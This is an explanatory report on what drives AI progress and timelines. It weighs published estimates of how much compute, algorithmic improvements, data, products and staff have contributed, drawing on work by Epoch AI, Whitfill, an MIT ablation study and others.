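# What drives AI timelines: capabilities research, compute, products and people

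## What does it mean for something to drive AI timelines?

AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive. They depend on how fast AI systems improve, and people disagree about what sets that pace. The candidates are research on algorithms, growth in computing power, the money and experience that companies gain from selling products, and the number and skill of the people developing AI.

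The disagreement matters to people who work on AI safety, because some of their projects also make AI more capable or easier to sell. For example, safety researchers did much of the early development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and it was later used in ChatGPT. A researcher weighing such a project wants to know how much sooner it would bring transformative AI. Bringing it forward by a year would be a serious drawback, unlike bringing it forward by ten minutes. How much a project speeds things up depends on which driver it affects, how strongly progress responds to that driver, and whether somebody else would soon have done the same work.

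### Four drivers

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more capable, chiefly through better algorithms, data and training methods. Its effect is clearest when a newer model outperforms an older one with less computing power. For example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

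Compute is computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and that GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years later, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses these estimates to illustrate the growth in training compute.

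Products give a developer revenue and experience. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Product experience is what a developer gains from deployment, including usage data, user ratings, failures, and knowledge of what customers want. For instance, a company that sells a coding assistant can see which bugs the assistant fails to fix and write new training tasks around them.

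Human capital is the number and skill of researchers and engineers. Total staff at the developers of the most advanced models grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Bengio and colleagues list the inputs differently, as compute, algorithms and data. Revenue and staff are missing from their list because they act indirectly. Revenue, for example, buys the chips used to train models. The four drivers therefore overlap. Suppose an engineer finds a better training method, and subscription income paid for both her salary and the chips she tested it on. All four drivers contributed to the result, so adding up their separate contributions would count it several times.

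Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers, draw these links as a graph. More capable models earn more revenue, and revenue pays for chips. Some of the chips train the next model, and others run the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms, which also make the next model more capable. Much of what a company spends on chips therefore pays for research, because experiments use most of its research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, while 90 per cent went to experimental compute, meaning runs that did not directly produce a released model.

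Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors fund most of AI developers' spending, based on their expectations rather than current revenue. A product that changes those expectations can therefore affect how much compute developers can buy, years before it earns back its cost. But Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply reduce their spending on larger training runs if the investments fail to generate revenue.

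### Effective compute, logarithms and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. An improvement of "3x a year" means that each year the same performance needs a third as much compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out to about 2.5x a year.

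*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between two measures of the same progress, the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. A safety researcher may care more about the rise in capability, since developers tend to use the compute they save to build better models.

Effective compute combines the two factors:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

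Effective compute is the amount of raw compute that would have produced the same model with the old algorithms. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute rose about 10,000-fold. Four years of efficiency gains at 3x a year multiply that by about 80, so effective compute rose about 800,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth closer to ten million-fold when it also counts improvements that developers make after the main training run.

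On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about two-thirds of the 800,000-fold gain and algorithms about one-third. Compute contributed a factor of 10,000 and algorithms a factor of 80. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so in powers of ten these contributions are 4.0 and 1.9, which add up to 5.9. Subtraction doesn't work because it credits nearly all of the gain to each factor. Without the better algorithms, the gain would shrink to 10,000-fold, so algorithms would seem to account for almost 99 per cent of it. Without the extra compute, it would shrink to 80-fold, so compute would seem to account for more than 99 per cent.

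A logarithmic scale also suits the relationship between compute and capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues find that this score rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On the slope they use, each tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore adds about as many points as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, though it takes ten times as many extra operations.

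Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this with evidence that much of the gain appears only in large training runs. If so, part of the gain counted as algorithmic in the formula would not have occurred without more compute.

Economists define the elasticity of an output with respect to an input as the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If research output has an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to staff, one per cent more staff yields 0.4 per cent more output, and doubling the staff yields only about 32 per cent more. Elasticities below one are common where people share equipment or pursue the same ideas. Elasticities also change over time. A laboratory gains a lot from another researcher while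 it has idle chips, but very little once its researchers have to wait for chips.

Research budgets give rough estimates of these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research spending as efficiently as possible, the elasticity of its research effort to each input equals that input's share of the spending. Such a company, if it spends a third of its research budget on salaries, would get about 0.33 per cent more research effort from one per cent more staff. But companies may divide their money badly, in which case the shares reflect only how valuable managers believe each input is.

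### Share, marginal effect and counterfactual effect

"Compute drives AI progress" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about compute's share of past progress, or about its marginal effect, which is how much a little more compute would add now. It can also be a claim about the counterfactual effect of one actor, such as a company that built a data centre. That effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the company. People arguing about timelines often switch between these meanings, even though the numbers can differ enormously.

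Suppose effective compute grows a million-fold over ten years, a thousand-fold from larger training runs and a thousand-fold from better algorithms. Algorithms then account for half of the growth on a log scale. Suppose also that ten thousand researchers work on algorithms, and that transformative AI needs another million-fold growth, which would take ten more years at the same pace.

If one more researcher of average ability joins for the whole decade, the workforce grows by 0.01 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.4, algorithmic progress is 0.004 per cent faster. Half of all progress comes from algorithms, so overall progress is 0.002 per cent faster, and transformative AI arrives about an hour and three-quarters sooner. If her employer would otherwise have hired someone nine-tenths as productive, her counterfactual effect is a tenth of that, or roughly ten minutes.

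It is still correct to credit researchers with half of the progress. If all ten thousand stopped work, the pace would halve and the wait would grow from ten years to twenty. But adding one more researcher would shorten the ten-year wait by less than two hours.

Few real researchers are average, and the example changes if the newcomer has an unusually good idea. Suppose she finds a method that raises efficiency by 10 per cent for everyone, a year before anyone else would have. Effective compute in this example grows about fourfold a year, so the method puts the field about 25 days ahead. Once the year is over, most of that lead disappears, and only the progress people made by building on the idea early remains. A safety project's effect on timelines can therefore depend as much on how soon someone else would have done the same work as on the size of the improvement.

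An input that accounts for a small share of past progress can still have a large marginal effect. An input that has hardly grown cannot explain much of that progress, but it may be the bottleneck. In that case, a modest increase in it would help more than a large increase in something plentiful.

### Two senses of "accelerate"

People say that a discovery "accelerated AI" both when it brought a date forward and when it raised the rate of progress. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the first an advancement and the second a speed-up. Ord writes about the whole future of humanity, but the distinction also applies to AI. An advancement moves the entire course of events earlier by a fixed amount, so if v(t) is the level at time t, the new level is v(t + δ). A speed-up compresses the course, so the new level is v(γt), with γ slightly above 1. With a one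 per cent speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101.

A permanent speedup in research saves more time the further away transformative AI is, but a one-time gain does not. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, a little below the rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for every training run would bring transformative AI about three and a half months closer, whether it was five years away or twenty, provided nobody else would have found the algorithm. A tool that permanently makes the whole field one per cent faster would save 18 days over five years and 72 days over twenty.

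Both figures are upper limits. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that a temporary burst of faster progress leaves a lasting head start if all areas advance together. If only some advance, the others may hold them back. For example, finding an algorithm a year early doesn't speed up the construction of a chip factory, which Bengio and colleagues estimate takes three to five years, so the field may lose some of its lead while it waits for hardware.

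Ord points out that if a speed-up was bound to happen eventually, whoever brings it about now has only achieved an advancement. His example is agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Similarly, if another laboratory would have built the one-per-cent research tool two years later, building it now raises the rate of progress for only those two years and saves about a week.

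A driver can also sustain the pace of progress without changing it. If training compute grows fivefold every year and capability rises with the logarithm of compute, compute adds the same amount of capability each year. It might then explain most of the total rise in capability but none of a sudden acceleration. An acceleration would have to come from something that began to grow faster, or from capability responding more strongly to something. The steady driver still matters for forecasts, because progress would slow if its growth stopped.

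### Where the main views differ

One view is that fundamentals such as compute and investment matter most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) argues this for the most advanced models, and attributes only a modest contribution to algorithms, both shared and proprietary. A second view is that research ideas matter most. One reason to take this view seriously, given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that developers can use a better algorithm immediately in their next training run. A third view is that particular events and products matter greatly, because a success like ChatGPT can attract investment and start a race between companies. Safety researchers debated this point when they argued over RLHF.

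Separating these claims resolves some of the disagreement. Compute could account for the largest share of past progress, and a single product launch could still have moved the date by leading investors to pay for more compute. People still disagree about whether another company would soon have launched something similar if the first had not. Those who stress fundamentals expect that one would have, because chips were cheap and capital was available. Those who stress events doubt that a similar launch would have come so soon or had the same effect on investors.

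## How much of past AI progress came from compute and how much from algorithms?

Researchers can measure training compute fairly directly but not the quality of algorithms, so they estimate algorithmic progress with a method from economics. Economists measure how much a country's output grew, subtract the growth they attribute to extra workers and machinery, and treat the rest, called the Solow residual, as a gain in productivity. In AI, the output is performance on some test and the measured input is training compute. Researchers subtract the improvement they attribute to extra compute and count the rest as algorithmic progress.

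Suppose a 2020 model scores 40 points on a test, and a 2022 model trained with ten times the compute scores 70. Suppose also that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points when the training method stays the same. Compute then accounts for 15 of the 30 extra points, and better algorithms account for the other 15. Two years of better algorithms therefore raised the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.2 each year.

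The estimate depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. If it adds only 10, the remainder is 20 points, which is worth a hundredfold increase in compute, or 10x a year. If it adds 20, the remainder is 10 points, and the rate falls to about 1.8x a year. The two models and their scores are the same in all three cases. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from this number.

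### What the remainder contains

Better algorithms are only part of the remainder. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post by the researcher Anson Ho, calls the remainder "software progress" because Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and process the text heavily, and add synthetic text that teaches the skills they want. They also buy training data. Ho notes that Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

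The evidence on how much data matters is mixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison of training datasets in which the researchers claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their own dataset. But most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

Part of the remainder is uncounted compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's own training run, so they attribute gains from the larger model's compute to better software.

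Post-training, everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, is another source of gains. It includes RLHF and the training that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for it, so most estimates only partly capture it. Measurement error also ends up in the remainder, because outsiders often have to guess a model's training compute and developers can train for a particular benchmark, which raises a model's score more than its usefulness.

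### The threefold estimate

For the years before 2023, the best-known figure is a gain of about 3x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models, 25 of which they evaluated themselves. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. For 231 of the models they also had the release date, the size and the amount of training text. They started from a standard formula for a model's prediction error:

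L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of training text count for more every year, at a constant rate of growth. If a 2020 model predicts better than a 2016 model with the same N and D, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

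Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval. After a later update to the data, Epoch AI still gives a central estimate of 3x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 64x.

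If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, compute then accounts for 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42 per cent. But nobody has observed the 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and that a newer algorithm may save much less compute in a small model than in a large one.

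### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Ho and colleagues divided the credit in a second way, using the Shapley value, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. A member's contribution depends on who has already joined, so Shapley's method adds the members one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds.

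Suppose that compute and algorithms together cut a model's error from 100 to 40. More compute alone would have cut it to 50, and better algorithms alone to 80. If compute comes first, it removes 50 points and algorithms remove another 10. If algorithms come first, they remove 20 points and compute removes 40. Averaged over the two orders, compute removes 45 points and algorithms 15, so compute gets 75 per cent of the credit. Unlike simple subtraction, averaging always produces shares that add up to the whole.

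Ho and colleagues used four factors: more parameters, more training data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The table below adds the first two together as compute and the last two as algorithms. The recurrent network and the LSTM are older designs that read text one word at a time. Almost all current language models use the transformer design, and Gopher is a large transformer that DeepMind built.

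| Earlier model | Later model | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-2 | 75% | 25% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Compute gets more than the logarithmic calculation's 58 per cent in every row, though only just in the first. The results differ partly because the Shapley shares divide the fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while the logarithmic shares divide the growth in effective compute. The choice of models matters too, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher were all large for their time.

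In image recognition, the same technique attributed a larger share of the gains to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data, according to Ho and colleagues.

### Why newer estimates are higher

A simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues report for GPT-2 is an example. The result can depend heavily on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, but about every three weeks at 88 per cent.

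Sparse data can also produce absurd estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this method in 2025. Epoch AI's list of estimates gives his median result as 16x a year and his overall guess as 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x. These figures measure catching up, or how much less compute a later developer needs to match an earlier model. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because the later developer can distil the earlier model. Ho explains that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute, but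 doesn't give the developer with the largest budget a way past that level. Scher's figures therefore don't measure how much algorithms contributed to the best models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does look at the best models. It uses the score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale, rather than word prediction, and draws on results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To find out how much compute raises this score when the training method stays the same, the researchers first took three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about 0.39.

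The best models improved by about 0.55 a year. About 0.30 of that remained after subtracting the effect of compute, which is the gain a sixfold increase in compute would have produced. Algorithms, defined broadly to include data, therefore account for a little over half of the improvement.

However, the three LLaMA generations give different estimates of algorithmic progress: 5x a year for the first, 4x for the second and 20x for LLaMA 3.1. Their combined confidence intervals range from 1x to 50x. LLaMA 3.1 gives the highest figure because its scores rose least with compute, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of this figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also repeated the estimate using the models with the best estimated algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, and got about 9x a year.

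Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI post is 10x a year for all of training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. He presents it as a judgement and calls the evidence shoddy. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. That is well below 10x, though a comparison on one test can miss gains elsewhere.

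Reasoning models give Ho's guess some support. An earlier estimate he co-wrote puts the gain from the first of them at roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics questions. A single improvement of that size would add a lot to progress in the year it arrived, but it doesn't establish the rate of progress in the following years.

Other estimates are closer to the older figure. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling price of using open models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price reflects the cost of running a model as well as the cost of training it. The Epoch AI estimates are not fully independent either. Ho led the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper and wrote the Epoch post, and all three rely on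 public guesses about the compute behind commercial models.

### An experiment with professional work

Benchmarks may not reflect how useful a model is to people at work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each was randomly given one of 13 language models or no AI, then did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a trial. Experienced professionals graded the work, and good grades doubled a participant's pay.

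People finished about 8 per cent faster for each year by which their model was newer. Merali then related their speed to training compute and found that a tenfold increase went with a reduction of about 6 per cent in the time taken. Training compute grew 6.1x a year among the models he used, so compute would account for a reduction of 4.8 per cent a year, out of a total of 8.3 per cent. He attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms, and reports the split as 56 per cent compute and 44 per cent algorithms. (His rounded figures give 58 and 42, which is the split in his closing discussion.)

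The split is much less certain than those percentages suggest. The effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, meaning that a result at least this large would occur almost a third of the time if compute had no effect. The standard error is about as large as the effect itself, so a 95 per cent interval would include both no contribution from compute and a contribution larger than the total improvement. Merali's regression on compute also appears to leave out the release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the improvement attributed to compute may have come from algorithms.

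The result also depends on using speed as the measure. When Merali had the models do the tasks alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised the average grade by about half a point out of seven. When people did the tasks with a model's help, the average grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used. If we measured progress by the quality of this assisted work, we would find almost none to divide between compute and algorithms. The experiment is useful because it measures something people care about, but it can't settle which driver contributed more.

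### Do the estimates credit algorithms with too much?

Training compute has grown steadily, so newer models usually use more of it. This makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better because of its algorithms or its compute, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. By itself, this problem makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a statistical model can still separate the two effects using cases where a newer model used no more compute than an older one.

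*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a different problem that does bias the estimate. The 2024 study assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given date. But some companies have better ones, and they know this from small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to buy. Their choice of scale therefore depends on the quality of their algorithms, which the researcher can't see.

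The direction of the error depends on how companies choose how much data to use. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms can release the leading model with a modest amount of data. If it cares only about leading, it has no reason to pay for more. Companies with worse algorithms then use more data and get disappointing results, so data looks less useful than it is and the method attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms. But the companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both take good engineers. In that case, the method attributes too little of the improvement to algorithms.

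Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and setting the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 93 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden algorithmic quality was −0.5, and 16.5 per cent when it was +0.5. He warns that the exact size of these errors depends on how much he assumed companies differ.

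To test which case is real, Whitfill looked at experiments in which researchers trained models of many sizes with one fixed method. The exponent β, which describes how quickly more data reduces the error, was about 0.37 in those experiments, whereas the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress has β in its denominator, so to a first approximation the study would overstate the rate about ninefold. A gain of 2.8x a year would become about 1.12x, and compute would account for more than 90 per cent of progress.

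Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason is that Ho and colleagues generally left the constant E out of their fits, and a curve without a floor needs a smaller exponent to fit data that level off. Leaving E out would also lower the numerator of the ratio, so the rate need not change much, and they report that including E hardly changed their result. The ninefold correction is therefore better treated as a warning that the estimate is fragile than as a new estimate.

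In his Epoch AI post, Ho called the criticism of his paper "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual comparisons of models suggest it. Whitfill and two colleagues have also produced an estimate, which Ho lists as 3x a year, with an interval from 2x to 40x.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by measuring the effect of compute where the training method doesn't vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the LLaMA families, but twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a claim about the whole field. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments to estimate past progress. The researchers trained small models with older and newer methods, measured how much compute each change saved, and extrapolated to the size of models in 2023. They could account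 for efficiency gains of about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x in the 2024 study.

That figure depends on a very long extrapolation, though not on companies' choices. When the researchers changed one estimated difference between the old and new designs by 25 per cent either way, the total gain by 2023 ranged from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold, or roughly 1.8x to 2.6x a year. Their total also leaves out gains from better data and reasoning models, so some of the gap between 2.1x and the higher estimates may be real progress they didn't try to measure.

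### Did compute contribute more than algorithms?

If training compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is:

compute share = ln c / (ln c + ln a)

Compute contributed more than half of past progress if c is larger than a, and less than half if it is smaller. Published figures for c are fairly close together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 4.1x a year for notable models, and Merali's sample gives 6.1x. The figures for a vary much more, as the table shows.

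| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute share if compute grows 4x | 5x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 3x (Ho and colleagues) | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| 6x (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 10x (Epoch AI) | 38% | 41% | 44% |

With compute growing 5x a year, compute accounts for most of the progress if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, but less than half if efficiency grows 6x a year. Both rates are well within the range of serious estimates. Ho's 80 per cent interval for efficiency growth, 2x to 50x a year, implies that compute's share is between 70 and 29 per cent. Any claim that progress came mainly from compute or mainly from algorithms therefore depends on which estimate is chosen.

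The 2.1x and 3x figures cover the main training run up to 2023, while the 10x figure covers recent years and includes post-training, so the lower and higher figures could both be right. The 10x figure should also be compared with growth in all training compute, including compute used for post-training. If post-training compute has grown faster than compute for the main training runs, the last row understates compute's contribution.

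There is a fairly good case that compute contributed more than algorithms to progress in the main training runs up to 2023. The experimental reconstruction, the logarithmic split and the Shapley values all support this, and Whitfill's suggested correction would strengthen the case. For more recent models, the central estimates attribute slightly more progress to software, but much of what they count as software may be better data or compute used for other models.

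## Would algorithms have improved without more compute?

Algorithmic progress may depend on compute, so dividing past progress between the two may wrongly treat them as separate causes. Some algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If either dependence is strong, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

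### Testing the algorithms one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes how a group at MIT tried to find out which changes produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. The group started with ablations, which test how much worse a system gets when researchers remove one component or replace it with an older version. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a fixed error.

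| Modern component | Efficiency gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer rather than after it, which keeps training stable | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05x |

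Even these modest gains combine to less than their product. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer, gives a prediction that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the group measured a gain of 7.9x when it compared the two directly. For four changes that developers made to Transformers after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x.

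The group suggests that this is because components suit one another. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Someone who judged the modern engine by that swap would overestimate its contribution.

Some important changes are hard to test on small models, so the group took estimates of their gains from other papers. These were 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into units. Including these brings the total gain for small models to about 76x, which is still 1/290 of 22,000x.

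### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Algorithms whose advantage grows with the training run could explain the missing gains. To test this, the group trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the results for each design:

error − 1.9 = a / T^α

T is training compute, and 1.9 is the group's estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α describes how quickly more compute reduces the rest, called the reducible error. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of a Transformer's reducible error but only about 14 per cent of an LSTM's.

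This difference matters more as training runs grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so later changes to the Transformer seem to help about equally at every size.

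The second scale-dependent change the group identified was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate, which became known as the Chinchilla rule after the team's model. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 3.2 times as much of each. By the MIT group's formula, the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is about 1.8x for a training run of 10²¹ FLOP and 7x for one of 10²³.

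The group then combined everything to estimate the total gain for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that help at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The estimate still falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Many small improvements that the group didn't test might explain part of the gap, and so might errors in the exponents.

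The 2023 figure depends heavily on those exponents. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and, by the usual rule of thumb, took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure extends the curves about 65,000-fold beyond the data. Extrapolating from small models is risky, and it is part of the reason Kaplan's rule was wrong. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, but the group found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The 3.7x figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

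The group cites earlier studies that disagree about whether a model's design affects the exponent. One found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech, while work on machine translation found little difference between designs. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the 352x figure is much less certain.

If the group is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody discovers a better algorithm. Suppose a developer keeps one mixture-of-experts Transformer design and trains a larger model every year. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because Transformers benefit more from scale, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. Someone who uses the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress, although only the amount of compute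 has changed.

### What better algorithms do when compute stays fixed

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a line to relate capability to the logarithm of compute. Better algorithms could raise the whole line, which would add the same amount of capability to small and large runs, or make it steeper, which would add more to large runs. The paper assumes the first in its estimates and leaves the second for future work.

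In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple formulas for capability (C) based on algorithmic quality (A) and training compute (T). The usual one is C = A·T. The other is an extreme case of scale-dependence, C = min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The table starts with A and T both at 100.

| | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|
| A = 100, T = 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
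| A = 1,000, T = 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| A = 100, T = 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| A = 1,000, T = 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold under the first formula, but under the second it has no effect until there is enough compute to take advantage of it. When algorithms and compute improve together, both formulas give the same answer, so we can't tell from a history of steady growth in both which formula is closer to the truth.

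The MIT group's experiments used models too small to conclusively rule out the first formula, although Cunningham and colleagues write that they do. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation of the MIT results, which economists call directed technical change. Researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they developed algorithms for large training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that would only work on chips they would never have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

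The scaling experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, because they measure how existing algorithms behave, not what researchers would have found under other conditions. If researchers could easily have changed direction, a compute shortage would slow them less than the past suggests.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, draws cautious conclusions from the same findings. Forethought treats scale-dependence as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute. One possible reason is that existing algorithms yield more as training runs grow, even if nobody is allowed to look for new ones. It sees only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

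### How much compute goes into experiments

Researchers also need compute to recognise a good algorithm. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted well-known advances by whether they depend on compute, and found that the most important ones tended to depend on it. In a small model, these compute-dependent advances either had no effect or slightly reduced performance. A researcher who could run only small tests might therefore have rejected some of the best ideas of the past decade.

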